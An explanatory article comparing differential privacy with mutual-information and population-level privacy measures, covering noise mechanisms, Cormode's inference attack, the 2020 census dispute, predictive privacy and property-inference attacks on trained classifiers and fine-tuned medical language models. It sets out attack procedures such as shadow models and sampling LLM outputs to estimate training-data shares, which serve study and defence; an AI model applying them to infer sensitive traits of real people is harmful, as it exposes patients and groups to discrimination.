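# Differential privacy compared with mutual-information and population-level privacy measures in machine learning

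## What do differential privacy and mutual information measure?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and organisations including the US Census Bureau, Apple, Google and Meta have since adopted it. Mutual information, which comes from the information theory Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures how much, on average, one learns about one quantity by seeing another. Researchers use both to measure how much information leaks when someone publishes a statistic or a machine-learning model built from private records. NIST, the US standards agency, describes differential privacy as fairly mature but lacking common standards, so *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to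 help organisations understand software vendors' claims about it.

Suppose a hospital holds 10,000 patient records and wants to publish something from them. It might be a count, say the number of patients with diabetes, or a model that predicts which patients will come back within a month. The hospital could have three different things to hide:

- one patient's record, so that nobody can work out whether a particular person has diabetes
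- the whole set of records, so that nobody can rebuild the database or a large part of it
- the share of patients who have the disease, which an insurer might hold against everyone in the district

The share is a population property, a fact about a group rather than any single member. Attackers can sometimes estimate such a property from a trained model alone, an attack called property inference.

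The mechanism is the procedure, usually randomized, that turns the dataset into a public output. The release is that output, which may be a number, a table, a model or the model's answers.

### Why exact answers leak

The randomness is there because exact answers can reveal information about individuals. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, imagine a company with 25 employees that announces an average salary of $500,000. It hires one more person, Rick, and updates the average to $505,000. Anyone can now calculate Rick's salary, though neither announcement mentions him: 26 × $505,000 − 25 × $500,000 = $630,000. Similarly, if the hospital publishes an exact count of 1,200 diabetics on Monday and 1,201 on Tuesday, anyone who knows that only one patient arrived in between can infer that the patient has diabetes. If each figure includes some random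 error, these calculations no longer give a definite answer.

### The definition

Differential privacy makes this idea precise by comparing pairs of datasets. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. Fioretto and colleagues mostly use the add-or-remove version, in which one dataset has one more person than the other. *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint* (Cuff and Yu, 2016) keeps the size fixed and replaces one record with another. The choice can affect how much noise a mechanism needs. In a histogram of patients' ages, replacing one patient's record can change two counts, while adding or removing a patient changes only one.

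A mechanism M is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible releases,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The condition covers every pair, so it also holds with D and D′ swapped, and the two probabilities stay within a factor of e^ε of each other. That factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. At ε = 0 every dataset produces the same distribution of releases, so privacy is perfect but the releases are useless because they carry no information about the data.

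Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects, meets the definition of differential privacy but predates it by four decades. In a common version, each patient is asked whether they have a disease and privately flips a coin. On tails the patient answers truthfully. On heads the patient flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A patient with the disease then answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and a patient without it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Any single "yes" may have come from the coin, but the analyst can still estimate the fraction p of patients who have the disease, because the expected fraction of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2.

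ε also limits how much a release can change an attacker's beliefs. Cuff and Yu note that if an attacker knows every record but one, seeing the release changes the logarithm of their odds about that record by at most ε. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who gave the remaining patient a 50% chance of having diabetes would end up with an estimate between 47.5% and 52.5%.

A looser form of the definition has a second number, delta (δ):

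Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

δ is roughly, though not exactly, the probability that the ε limit fails. Fioretto and colleagues advise keeping δ far below 1/N, where N is the number of records. Otherwise, a mechanism could pick one of the hospital's 10,000 patients at random, publish that patient's entire file, and still satisfy the replacement version of the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000. So the hospital would want a δ of one in a million or less.

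Both numbers describe the mechanism. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) stress in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* that differential privacy is never a property of a dataset. It is not a property of a release either. Nobody can tell whether a published figure of 1,193 is private by looking at it, because that depends on how the hospital produced it.

### Adding noise to a count

The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity of the quantity, which is the most that one record can change it. *Counting Queries*, a NIST tutorial for programmers, explains that any count has a sensitivity of 1 because one person can change the total by at most one. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric, sharply peaked curve with density (1/2b)·e^(−|x|/b), where the scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε.

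With ε = 0.1, the value in the tutorial's code samples, b is 1/0.1 = 10. The noise then averages 10 in absolute value and stays below 30 about 95% of the time. If the true count is 1,200, the hospital might publish 1,193. A reader learns that roughly 12% of the patients have diabetes, give or take 0.3 percentage points.

Adding one diabetic patient raises the true count to 1,201 and shifts the whole probability curve of possible releases by one. At any value, the heights of the old and new curves differ by a factor of at most e^(1/10), which is e^ε for the chosen ε. Any published number is therefore at most e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour, so this method meets the definition.

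The same noise makes small counts useless. If four patients have a rare disease, the released count could easily be −7 or 15. NIST describes this as intended, because an accurate answer about a group of one would expose that person.

Noise can protect an average in the same way. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of averaging the ages of 10,000 people, all between 0 and 100. One person can change the average by at most about 0.01 years (100/10,000). At ε = 0.5, the noise therefore has scale 0.02, and the published average is within about 0.06 years of the true one 95% of the time.

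Laplace noise gives the pure form, with δ = 0. Gaussian noise, drawn from the bell curve, gives the form with a small positive δ. Gaussian noise is a poor choice for a single count, but it has an advantage when a mechanism publishes many numbers at once. This is because the two kinds of noise depend on different measures of sensitivity. Gaussian noise depends on the straight-line length of the change one record can cause, while Laplace noise depends on the sum of the separate changes. Suppose the hospital publishes counts for 10,000 yes-or-no attributes, and one patient could affect all of them. The sum of the changes is 10,000, but the straight-line length is only 100. Ünsal and Önen (2022) point out in *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* that Gaussian noise can be much smaller in such cases.

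### What happens after the release, and after many releases

Three rules make the definition usable in practice. One is post-processing, which means that no computation on a release can weaken its guarantee unless it uses the original records again. The same ε still applies if the hospital rounds a count of −7 up to zero, or if an attacker combines the published figures with voter rolls, newspapers or data collected later.

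Differential privacy also composes. If the hospital publishes several releases from the same records, their epsilons add up, and so do their deltas. Ten overlapping counts at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of 1. Counts of separate groups, such as the age bands of a histogram, have a total ε of only 0.1, because under add-or-remove each patient affects just one of them. Organisations therefore treat ε as a budget. NIST's tutorial gives an example using the Python library Diffprivlib, in which a programmer sets a total budget of ε = 1 and requests one histogram at 0.5 and another at 0.8. The second request produces an error because it would exceed the budget.

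Adding up the losses from many releases overstates the total loss. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give a tighter bound for k releases, whose main term grows with the square root of k, but which adds a small extra δ. For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01 each, addition gives 10, while the tighter bound gives about 1.8 with an extra δ of one in a million.

A mechanism that is ε-differentially private for one record is kε-differentially private for any k records together. The proof changes one record at a time and multiplies the factors of e^ε. If ε = 0.1 for one patient, a family of four has ε = 0.4, so changing all four records can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 1.5, which is still decent protection. A group of 100 patients has ε = 10, and all 10,000 patients together have ε = 1,000, a bound that in practice excludes nothing. This weakening is unavoidable if the release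 is to be useful, because a useful count must be able to change when the hospital replaces all its patients with other people.

### Training a model

The hospital can protect each step of a model's training, usually with DP-SGD, a private version of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent repeatedly takes a small batch of records, computes the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on them (the gradient), and adjusts them slightly in that direction. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each record and clips it, shrinking it if it exceeds a fixed length. It then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise proportional to that length before updating the model. Clipping limits how much one patient can change the sum (its sensitivity), which for a count is 1. *A Survey on Statistical, Information and Estimation-Theoretic Views on Privacy*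 (Hsu, Martinez et al., 2021) describes the whole run as a sequence of Gaussian mechanisms, so composition gives the total ε and δ, and post-processing extends them to the finished model and every prediction it makes.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

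Mutual information is the drop in entropy that comes from seeing something else:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. It is zero exactly when the two quantities are independent, and it is symmetric: Y tells as much about X as X tells about Y.

In randomised response, let X be whether a patient has the disease and Y the answer the patient gives, and suppose the prior probability of disease is 1/2. The entropy of X is then 1 bit. The probability of disease is 3/4 after a "yes" and 1/4 after a "no", so the remaining entropy is 0.81 bits in either case. The mutual information between X and Y is therefore 0.19 bits, or 0.13 nats.

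If only 12% of patients have the disease, the same coin flips convey just 0.08 bits, because there was less uncertainty to remove. The survey's ε is ln 3 in both cases. Computing mutual information requires a probability distribution for the data, as Cuff and Yu emphasize, whereas ε depends only on the mechanism. Mutual information also averages over the possible releases, while ε limits how much each one can reveal.

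### Three secrets, three quantities

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y | Z), is the information that Y gives about X to somebody who already knows Z. It gives each of the hospital's secrets its own formula. In these formulas, X is the whole dataset, X_i is patient i's record, Y is the release, and θ (theta) is the population property, here the share of patients with diabetes.

- For one patient's record the quantity is I(X_i;Y | the other records). It measures what the release adds for an attacker who already holds the other 9,999 files. Cuff and Yu take its largest value over all patients and all possible data distributions, and in that form it is a close relative of differential privacy itself.
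- For the whole dataset it is I(X;Y). Cuff and Yu remark that this can serve as a measure of usefulness as well as of leakage, since a release that conveys nothing about the data is of no help to the analyst either.
- For the population property it is I(θ;Y). Hsu and colleagues write the general version as I(S;Y), where S is any sensitive attribute linked to the data. Their own examples are personal ones, such as a political preference, but a share fits the same slot.

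Later sections use these three forms. They can come out very differently for one and the same release, as the noisy diabetes count at ε = 0.1 shows. Suppose an outsider thinks the share is either 12% or 15%, with equal odds, and that for a given share each patient's diagnosis is independent of the others. Then:

- I(X_i;Y | the other records) is about 0.0006 nats, next to nothing.
- I(X;Y) is about 1.7 nats, or 2.5 bits, out of the roughly 5,700 bits of uncertainty in the full column of diagnoses.
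- I(θ;Y) is very nearly 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which is all there was to learn. The two shares imply counts of around 1,200 and 1,500, and noise of scale 10 does not blur a gap of 300.

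## Does differential privacy stop inferences drawn from population facts?

Differential privacy does not stop these inferences, and its designers did not intend it to. The hospital's noisy diabetes count hid each patient's contribution but still revealed the share of patients who have the disease. Someone can then use that share to infer a particular person's risk, even if that person is not a patient.

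Suppose the hospital publishes another noisy count, showing that about 600 of its 1,000 patients who are over 70 and obese have diabetes. An insurer then receives an application from Ms K, who is 72 and obese and has never been a patient there. The insurer had assumed the general rate of 12%, but now puts her chance of diabetes at about 60% and doubles her premium. With noise of scale 10, the published share will lie between 57% and 63% about 95% of the time, and the insurer would charge Ms K more at any share in that range.

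Ms K has lost what Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014) call "population privacy" in *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning*. They write that revealing that the members of some family are highly susceptible to a genetic condition might violate population privacy, while revealing that a specific patient has the condition would violate individual privacy. They reserve the word "privacy" for the individual kind because people cannot easily protect themselves from what other people's data reveal. That is a reasonable ground for a narrow technical definition, though the family might see the same difficulty as a reason for more protection.

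### Cormode's attack

The computer scientist Graham Cormode did to real data what the insurer does to Ms K. In the attack that Cormode (2011) describes in *Personal privacy vs population privacy*, the attacker wants one sensitive fact about a person, say their occupation, and can see some ordinary ones, such as sex, education and weekly hours. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2018), a report version of the paper, sets out the procedure:

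1. The attacker asks the data owner for counts. For every occupation and every value of every visible attribute, the attacker wants to know how many people have both: how many clerical workers are women, how many work 26 to 40 hours, and so on.
2. The owner adds noise and releases the counts. Each person falls into one cell of each table, so with m visible attributes the sensitivity is m and the noise has scale m/ε.
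3. The attacker raises any negative count to zero, adds one to every count so that no probability is exactly zero, and divides to get proportions, such as the share of clerical workers who are women.
4. To guess the occupation of a person with visible attributes t₁, …, tₘ, the attacker computes Pr[s] · Pr[t₁|s] · … · Pr[tₘ|s] for each occupation s and picks the largest.

This is a naive Bayes classifier, called naive because it multiplies the proportions as if the attributes were independent within each occupation. The attacker's arithmetic is post-processing, so the classifier has the same ε as the counts.

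Cormode ran the attack on 30,718 records from the Adult data, a census-like survey in the University of California, Irvine's machine-learning repository. With five visible attributes, ε = 0.1 means noise of scale 50, which is ample to hide any one person. But suppose the data contain 4,000 clerical workers, of whom 2,700 are women. Noise of 50 in either direction changes the share of women from 67.5% to about 66% or 69%, so the attack's guesses hardly change. Cormode explains that the noise is large compared with one person's contribution but small compared with the population's.

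Always guessing the most common of the fourteen occupations in the data would be right 13% of the time, and always guessing the most common of the seven marital statuses would be right 45% of the time. The classifier was more accurate than these baselines, and its accuracy fell only gradually as ε shrank. Even at ε = 0.01, a tenth of the smallest value researchers commonly used at the time, Cormode describes the accuracy as non-trivial.

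Cormode also withheld some records from the counts and tested the classifier on them. It was about as accurate for these people as for those whose records were counted. The attack worked on the people left out because they resembled the people counted.

The classifier also gives a probability for each guess, so an attacker can act only on the confident ones. It assigned more than 80% probability to a single marital status for over 8,000 people, about a quarter of the data, but to a single occupation for only a few hundred. Accuracy on such confident guesses reached 85% in some cases.

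These results are limited because occupation and marital status are not very private, and most guesses about occupation carried little confidence. The attacker also never learns which guesses are right. Cormode concedes this, but adds that a wrong belief can hurt a person as much as a correct one, for example when it leads an insurer to refuse cover.

Cormode compared the attack with Daniel Kifer's attack on l-diversity, an older method of anonymisation. Under l-diversity, the owner publishes records in small groups and conceals which member of a group has which sensitive value. Kifer's attack had persuaded many researchers to give up on such methods. With groups of seven, it guessed fewer than 30% of occupations correctly, a smaller share than Cormode's classifier guessed from differentially private counts. Cormode argued that anyone who rejects l-diversity because of Kifer's attack should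 reject differential privacy for the same reason. The comparison covers only this kind of inference, and Cormode acknowledged that l-diversity is open to other attacks.

### Is it a disclosure?

Cormode's attack stays within the guarantee of differential privacy, and Cormode does not claim to have broken it. But the attack produces a disclosure under the statistician Tore Dalenius's 1977 definition, by which a release discloses something if it lets anyone determine a person's value more accurately than they could without it.

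Dwork had already shown why Dalenius's standard is so hard to meet. If an attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman, a survey of heights in Lithuania reveals Gross's height, even though Gross took no part in it. Any survey accurate enough to be worth publishing will similarly reveal information about someone to an attacker with the right background knowledge. Differential privacy therefore uses a weaker standard, which compares the release with what would have been released without the person's record.

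Cormode replies that the attacker does not need the unusual piece of background knowledge. The attacker need only assume that Gross's height relates to age, sex and ethnicity as it does for the people in a survey, which is usually a safe assumption. Cormode adds that an attacker who has become confident about somebody's secret does not care whether that person was in the data.

### The dispute over the 2020 census

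The argument became public in 2021, when the US Census Bureau was preparing to protect the 2020 census with differential privacy. The Bureau ran the system on the 2010 census and published the result so that outsiders could test the system. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared this result with the original 2010 tables, which the Bureau had protected by swapping some responses between areas.

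One of their tests was to predict the race of individual voters. Most states do not record race on their voter lists, so experts in voting-rights cases estimate it from each voter's surname and address. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts from the racial make-up of the voter's census block and adjusts for how common the surname is in each group. For example, a surname might belong to 1 in 1,000 White people and 4 in 1,000 Black people. If we ignore other groups, a voter with that surname on a block that is half White and half Black is Black with probability (0.5 × 4)/(0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%. On a block that is 90% White, the probability is 31%.

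North Carolina does record race, so Kenny and colleagues could check their predictions for about 5.8 million voters there. This is how often the likeliest group was the wrong one:

| Names used | Original 2010 tables | DP, ε = 12.2 | DP, ε = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 15.1% | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| First and last | 12.1% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| First, middle and last | 10.0% | 9.9% | 10.3% |

About 70% of these voters are White, so guessing "White" every time would be wrong for 30% of them. The predictions are much better than that, and the noise made almost no difference to them. However, they rely heavily on names, and the statistics on names came partly from the voter files of six Southern states, apparently including North Carolina itself. This probably lowers the error rates in every column, but the comparison between columns still holds.

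In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) guessed, without using names, that each person belongs to the largest racial and ethnic group on their block, according to the differentially private tables. For 98% of people of voting age, these guesses were right 75% of the time on average. For 11%, they were right virtually every time, because many blocks contain only one group. The attack that had led the Census Bureau to adopt differential privacy was also right for 75% of the people it covered, but it covered 85% of the total and required their age and sex as well as their address.

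Francis does not conclude that the new system leaks. The Bureau had said openly that it permits inferences from aggregate statistics, and gave the example that 89.4% of people in Montana reported being White alone, so Alice can guess that Bob, who lives there, did too. Francis objects that the Bureau scored its own attack without subtracting what anybody could guess in this way, and so had no compelling evidence that it needed a new system. But comparing average accuracy can hide differences in whom the attacks expose. The majority guess is wrong about everyone who differs from their neighbours, and those people have the most to fear from an attack that rebuilds individual records.

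### The smoking argument

An early draft by Kenny and colleagues concluded that the Bureau's data "may not provide universal privacy protection". Ten specialists replied in June 2021, including Dwork, Nissim and Smith, three of the four people who introduced differential privacy. Their reply, *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021), uses an analogy to make its case.

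Medical studies show that smoking causes cancer. If we learn that Mr S, who is 40, smokes, we can infer that he has a raised risk of cancer. Researchers established the link before Mr S was born, so their work cannot have violated his privacy. Bun and colleagues write that to call it a violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

In the census case, a voter's name and address correspond to smoking, and race corresponds to cancer risk. The predicted race changes if the voter moves across the country or takes another name, just as Mr S's predicted risk would change if he were a non-smoker. Bun and colleagues conclude that the prediction describes a relationship between name, place and ethnicity, and is not about the individual. Differential privacy is supposed to let people learn such relationships, so they argue that the North Carolina result shows the new data are fit for use.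 They think Kenny and colleagues have confused learning that smoking causes cancer with learning the medical details of patients in a study. They add that the Bureau's 2010 protections turned out to be roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses.

In their August 2021 revision, Kenny and colleagues conceded that accurate prediction does not necessarily violate differential privacy. They still think the finding matters to the policy because race is perhaps the most sensitive item in the data, the noise interferes with drawing electoral districts, and people can predict race as well as before.

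### Testing the argument

The reply is right that no publisher of statistics could live by Dalenius's rule. Any finding worth having changes what somebody can reasonably believe about somebody else. But it does not follow that the release did nothing to the person on the receiving end, as Ms K's case makes plain. Suppose she had been a patient after all, one of the 600 with diabetes. There are then several ways to measure what the hospital did to her:

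- The insurer now thinks she has a 60% chance of diabetes. This is the absolute risk.
- Before the release the insurer thought 12%, so the release added 48 percentage points. This is roughly what Dalenius had in mind.
- Without her record, the count would have been 599 out of 999, or 59.96%. Taking part cost her 0.04 points. This is the counterfactual comparison, the one behind differential privacy.

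In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, most of them at the Census Bureau, check these three measures against a list of properties a good measure should have. They find that none has all of them, that the counterfactual measure has the most and that absolute risk has the fewest. One weakness of absolute risk is that it can rate a release of pure noise as risky. If the insurer had already read elsewhere that 60% of obese people over 70 have diabetes, it would still put Ms K's chance of having diabetes at 60% after such a release.

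Their list requires a measure to count nearly perfect inference about a person in the data as a high risk, which is hard to reconcile with the smoking argument. They imagine a dataset which reveals that all ten 43-year-old Asian Hispanic men in one zip code have cancer. If one of them had been left out of the dataset, the other nine records would still reveal his diagnosis. Noise would usually hide such a pattern in a group of ten, but it would not hide that all 300 residents of a census block are of one race.

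The analogy with smoking is weakest for facts about small groups, such as the racial make-up of a census block. The finding that smoking causes cancer did not depend on any particular smoker, and it holds for people in other countries and centuries. The make-up of a block describes only the few dozen or few hundred people who live there, and it is known only because they filled in their forms. Any one of them could have refused without changing the overall result, but if all of them had refused, the make-up would be unknown. The counterfactual test removes one person at a time, so it does not account for what the residents' records reveal together. Relatives raise a similar problem, because their records can still reveal information about someone who has withdrawn.

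At ε = 12.2, differential privacy allows one person's record to change the probability of a release by a factor of up to about 200,000. This limit applies to all the published tables together, and the real effect on any one table may be far smaller. Still, a guarantee this weak does little to establish that the prediction would have been the same without the voter. The prediction would have been much the same because one person rarely changes the majority on a block.

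Ms K pays the premium, so it doesn't help much to say that the prediction is not about her. Her quoted risk of 60% would be lower if she were younger or thinner, and in that sense it describes a relationship between age, weight and diabetes. Mr S is also a convenient example, because his doctor can use the inference to help him and somebody first had to tell us that he smokes. The North Carolina predictions, by contrast, needed only a name and an address, which the voter file supplies for everyone on it.

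The counterfactual test is useful to a person who has received a census form or a hospital consent form and wants to know whether taking part would leave them worse off. The relevant number for that decision is the difference of 0.04 points. The 48 points matter when an official decides whether to publish the table at all.

Cormode's examples show why no general rule will settle that second question. Researchers often report findings to the public as conditional probabilities, for example that two glasses of wine a day halve the chance of heart disease. A reader who changes their habits as a result benefits from the study. A healthcare provider could use the same probability to decide which patients to treat first, and a patient who does not drink might object. The reader and the provider use the same statistic, which, as Cormode points out, may be exactly what the researchers collected the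 data to learn.

### Group privacy and predictive privacy

Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, observe that large-scale data analysis usually looks for types of people rather than individuals, and that the resulting decisions can put a whole group at risk without anyone identifying a member. They ask whether privacy could belong to a group as such, rather than being the sum of its members' separate interests. The contributors to their book disagree on what counts as a group. Some mean political collectives or ethnic groups, and others mean groupings created by an algorithm.

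Algorithmic groupings are the hard case because it is unclear who could exercise a right on the group's behalf. "Obese applicants over 70", for example, exist as a group only in the insurer's software. They have no spokesman, and most do not know they have been grouped. Mittelstadt (2017), in *From individual to group privacy in big data analytics*, argues that such people still share an interest in what others find out about the group and do with it. He proposes weighing that interest against individual privacy and the social, commercial and scientific benefits of the analysis, rather than treating it as an absolute right.

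*Predictive privacy*, by the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2021), still treats the individual as the victim. Under its definition, somebody violates a person's predictive privacy by predicting sensitive information about them from data about many other people, against their will or without their knowledge, if the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction need not be correct. In one example, American retailers learned to recognise pregnant customers from their purchases, in some cases before the women themselves knew. They had found the pattern in the shopping records of earlier customers who later bought baby products.

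Mühlhoff thinks the wrong occurs when someone crosses what he calls the prediction gap, the step from a probability to a decision about a person. Suppose a model gives Ms K a 60% chance of diabetes. The insurer has to act, so it treats her as a diabetic, betting that she is not among the 40% who don't have the disease. Mühlhoff considers it generally wrong to treat people on the basis of such bets, even reasonable ones. This view would condemn much of ordinary insurance and credit, and he does suggest that there may be good reasons to give up predictive analytics altogether.

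He is more accommodating about smoking, and treats the finding that it raises the risk of cancer as beneficial general knowledge. He contrasts this with a published model that could predict a rare, incurable genetic disease from easily available data. Employers and insurers could apply it to anyone, including people who do not know they have the disease and might not want to know. He does not treat every inference as a violation, so the charge of defining science as an attack mostly does not apply to him. He objects to certain uses, and wants society to decide case by case who may hold a model and for what purpose. He also thinks the people who supply the data have a duty to those on whom others will use the model. Consent forms do not address this duty, because they cover only the signer's own data.

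In a shorter essay, *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, Mühlhoff calls differential privacy the antagonist of predictive privacy. He argues that a promise of rigorous anonymity makes people more willing to hand over sensitive data, which companies use to train predictive models that then sort everyone else. He suspects that industry promotes differential privacy for this reason, but the essay offers no evidence of the motive. Differential privacy does not improve a model's predictions, and its noise usually makes them slightly worse. If Mühlhoff is right, the harm comes from people sharing more data because they feel reassured. Researchers could measure how much more people share when a company promises them differential privacy.

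*You Still See Me* (2024) argues that when a system's purpose is to learn things about people, accuracy can itself be the intrusion, however well the method protects each record, because data about people like you help the system infer things about you. Engineers, by contrast, usually describe a trade-off in which a good method protects privacy while keeping the results accurate. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) examines schools and universities that use models to predict who will drop out or cheat. Current ideas of privacy do not count the resulting harms as violations, since the students gave their data voluntarily or the data were already public. The paper proposes judging privacy by how well it shields people from harm.

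Not all recent work moves in this direction. *Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) proposes a measure that a designer can aim at the particular queries that need protecting. It presents as an advantage that a mechanism can score well while publishing fairly accurate statistics about groups. The paper contrasts this with "group privacy" in the technical sense, the kε guarantee for k records together, which is quite different from what Taylor and colleagues mean by the term. A small kε for all the obese patients over 70 would protect Ms K, but nobody could learn anything about those patients from the table.

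### What the official guidance promises

In the December 2023 draft of the US standards agency's guidelines, Near and colleagues list as a key takeaway that differential privacy "does not prevent somebody from making inferences about you". Their example is a hypothetical finding that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Leaving out one Joe would not change the finding, so anyone can conclude that a given Joe probably likes these lattes, even a Joe who appears in no records.

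The same draft redefines "inferential disclosure", which statisticians had long used for any release that allows a more confident guess about a person. The draft states that differential privacy still does not prevent all disclosures in that sense. It then adopts a newer definition, under which inferential disclosure occurs when access to the data teaches someone something about a person that they could not have learned without that person's data. By this definition, differential privacy gives strong protection against inferential disclosure. Both statements are correct, but a reader who sees only the second could easily assume that it uses the older definition. When NIST announced the final guidelines in March 2025, it said that they would help readers to evaluate the promises "made (and not made)" when an organisation deploys differential privacy.

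NIST also publishes a broader Privacy Framework, a guide to running an organisation's privacy programme. In *Mitigating Inference Risks with the NIST Privacy Framework*, Landis and Kroll (2024) judged the controls that go with it insufficient to manage the risk of someone inferring sensitive facts from harmless ones. A hospital that followed both documents would know how much noise to add to its count of obese patients with diabetes, but would find much less help in deciding whether to publish the count.

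## Can group statistics of the training data be read from a trained model?

Group statistics of the training data can often be estimated from a trained model, though usually less precisely than from a published table. Cormode's attacker started from counts that the data owner had released. A hospital might instead publish only a model that predicts which patients will come back within a month. The model's predictions still depend to some extent on the makeup of its training records, such as the share of patients with diabetes or the share who were women. Property inference, which many papers call distribution inference, tries to estimate such shares from the model.

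Group statistics can also reveal business secrets. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, describe a company that trains a spam filter on its own emails. If someone learned from the filter, near the end of a financial quarter, that 80% of those emails were negative in tone rather than the 50% one might expect, they could guess that the company was doing badly before it reported its results. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk because it doesn't target any particular person, but the company would still want to prevent it.

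### The game

Suri and Evans define the attack as a game between a trainer and an attacker. Both know the general population of records and two ways of altering it. For the hospital, 10% of patients could have diabetes in one version and 12% in the other, with everything else the same.

1. The trainer flips a coin to choose one of the two versions.
2. The trainer draws a training set from that version and trains a model on it.
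3. The attacker gets the model, or at least the right to query it, and guesses which version the trainer used.

The attacker's advantage is the probability of answering "12%" when the share is 12%, minus the probability of answering "12%" when it is 10%. Blind guessing has an advantage of 0, and an attacker who is never wrong has an advantage of 1.

Membership inference works the same way, except that the coin decides whether one particular record goes into the training set. The two possible datasets are therefore neighbours, which is the case differential privacy covers. Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022) note in *Distribution inference risks* that ε limits the advantage of a membership attacker, who at ε = 0.1 is right at most 52.5% of the time.

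In the property game, the two training sets may have no records in common, and the attacker is not trying to learn about any individual record. If the hospital replaced all 10,000 patients with 10,000 others from the same district, the right answer would stay the same.

### Shadow models

In 2013, Giuseppe Ateniese and colleagues first described how an attacker could infer group statistics of the training data from a trained model. They attacked two older kinds of classifier and could tell, for example, the accent of the speakers whose recordings were used to train a speech-recognition system. Their approach is still common. The attacker trains many "shadow models", half on data in which one share of the records has a given trait and half on data with a different share. The attacker then trains a second classifier to tell the two sets of models apart and applies it to the victim's model.

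Karan Ganju and colleagues extended this to neural networks in 2018. This is difficult because reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change what the network computes, so a single network has a huge number of equivalent descriptions. Their classifier handles this by ignoring the order of the neurons.

Later attacks need only the model's predictions. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) feed the same test records to the victim's model and to 50 shadow models for each candidate share. They then use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, to find which set of shadow models gives predictions closer to the victim's. The attacker had to distinguish a training set that was half women from sets with other shares of women, from none to all. The attack was right 82.5% of the time on average on US census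 data and 94.5% on X-rays of hands. When the census model returned only its answer, without probabilities, the attack was still right 77% of the time.

These figures are less alarming than they sound, because it is easy to tell a training set that is half women from one that is one-fifth women. Suri and Evans therefore convert an attack's accuracy into the minimum number of records one would have to draw directly from the training population to guess equally well. The census attack was equivalent to about four records on average, and the X-ray attack to about twelve. Four records help somewhat in telling 50% from 20%, but almost not at all in telling 10% from 12%. So a classifier can reveal the rough make-up of its training data while revealing far less than the hospital's noisy count does.

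The attacker in these tests also has substantial advantages, most importantly access to records from the same population. The attack on the census model was most accurate when the shadow models were similar in complexity to the victim's, averaging 87% accuracy compared with 73% when they were not.

### Language models trained on patients' conversations

An attacker can get more information from a language model than from a classifier, because a language model can generate text that imitates its training data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called PropInfer to test how much this helps an attacker. They fine-tuned three open language models, Llama-1, Llama-3 and Pythia, on ChatDoctor, a collection of exchanges between patients and doctors. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further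 on specialised text. The models have about seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

They fine-tuned each model in two ways. In question-and-answer mode, the model learns to produce the doctor's reply to the patient's message. In chat-completion mode, it learns to predict the whole conversation, including the patient's part. The mode matters because a patient's gender mostly shows in the patient's own message, through words like "pregnancy" or "periods", while a diagnosis usually shows in the doctor's reply as well.

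For gender, Huang and colleagues made training sets of 6,500 conversations in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. For diagnoses, they used 50,000 conversations, of which 5.1% concerned mental disorders, 12.7% digestive disorders and 10.6% childbirth. They used GPT-4o for the labelling, and it agreed with human checkers on all 100 gender labels and 97% of the 200 diagnosis labels that were checked.

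The simpler attack needs only access to the model. The attacker uses three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and has the model generate 2,000 continuations of each. GPT-4o then labels each text as coming from a woman or a man. The attacker discards the unclear ones and uses the proportion of women among the rest as the estimate for the training data.

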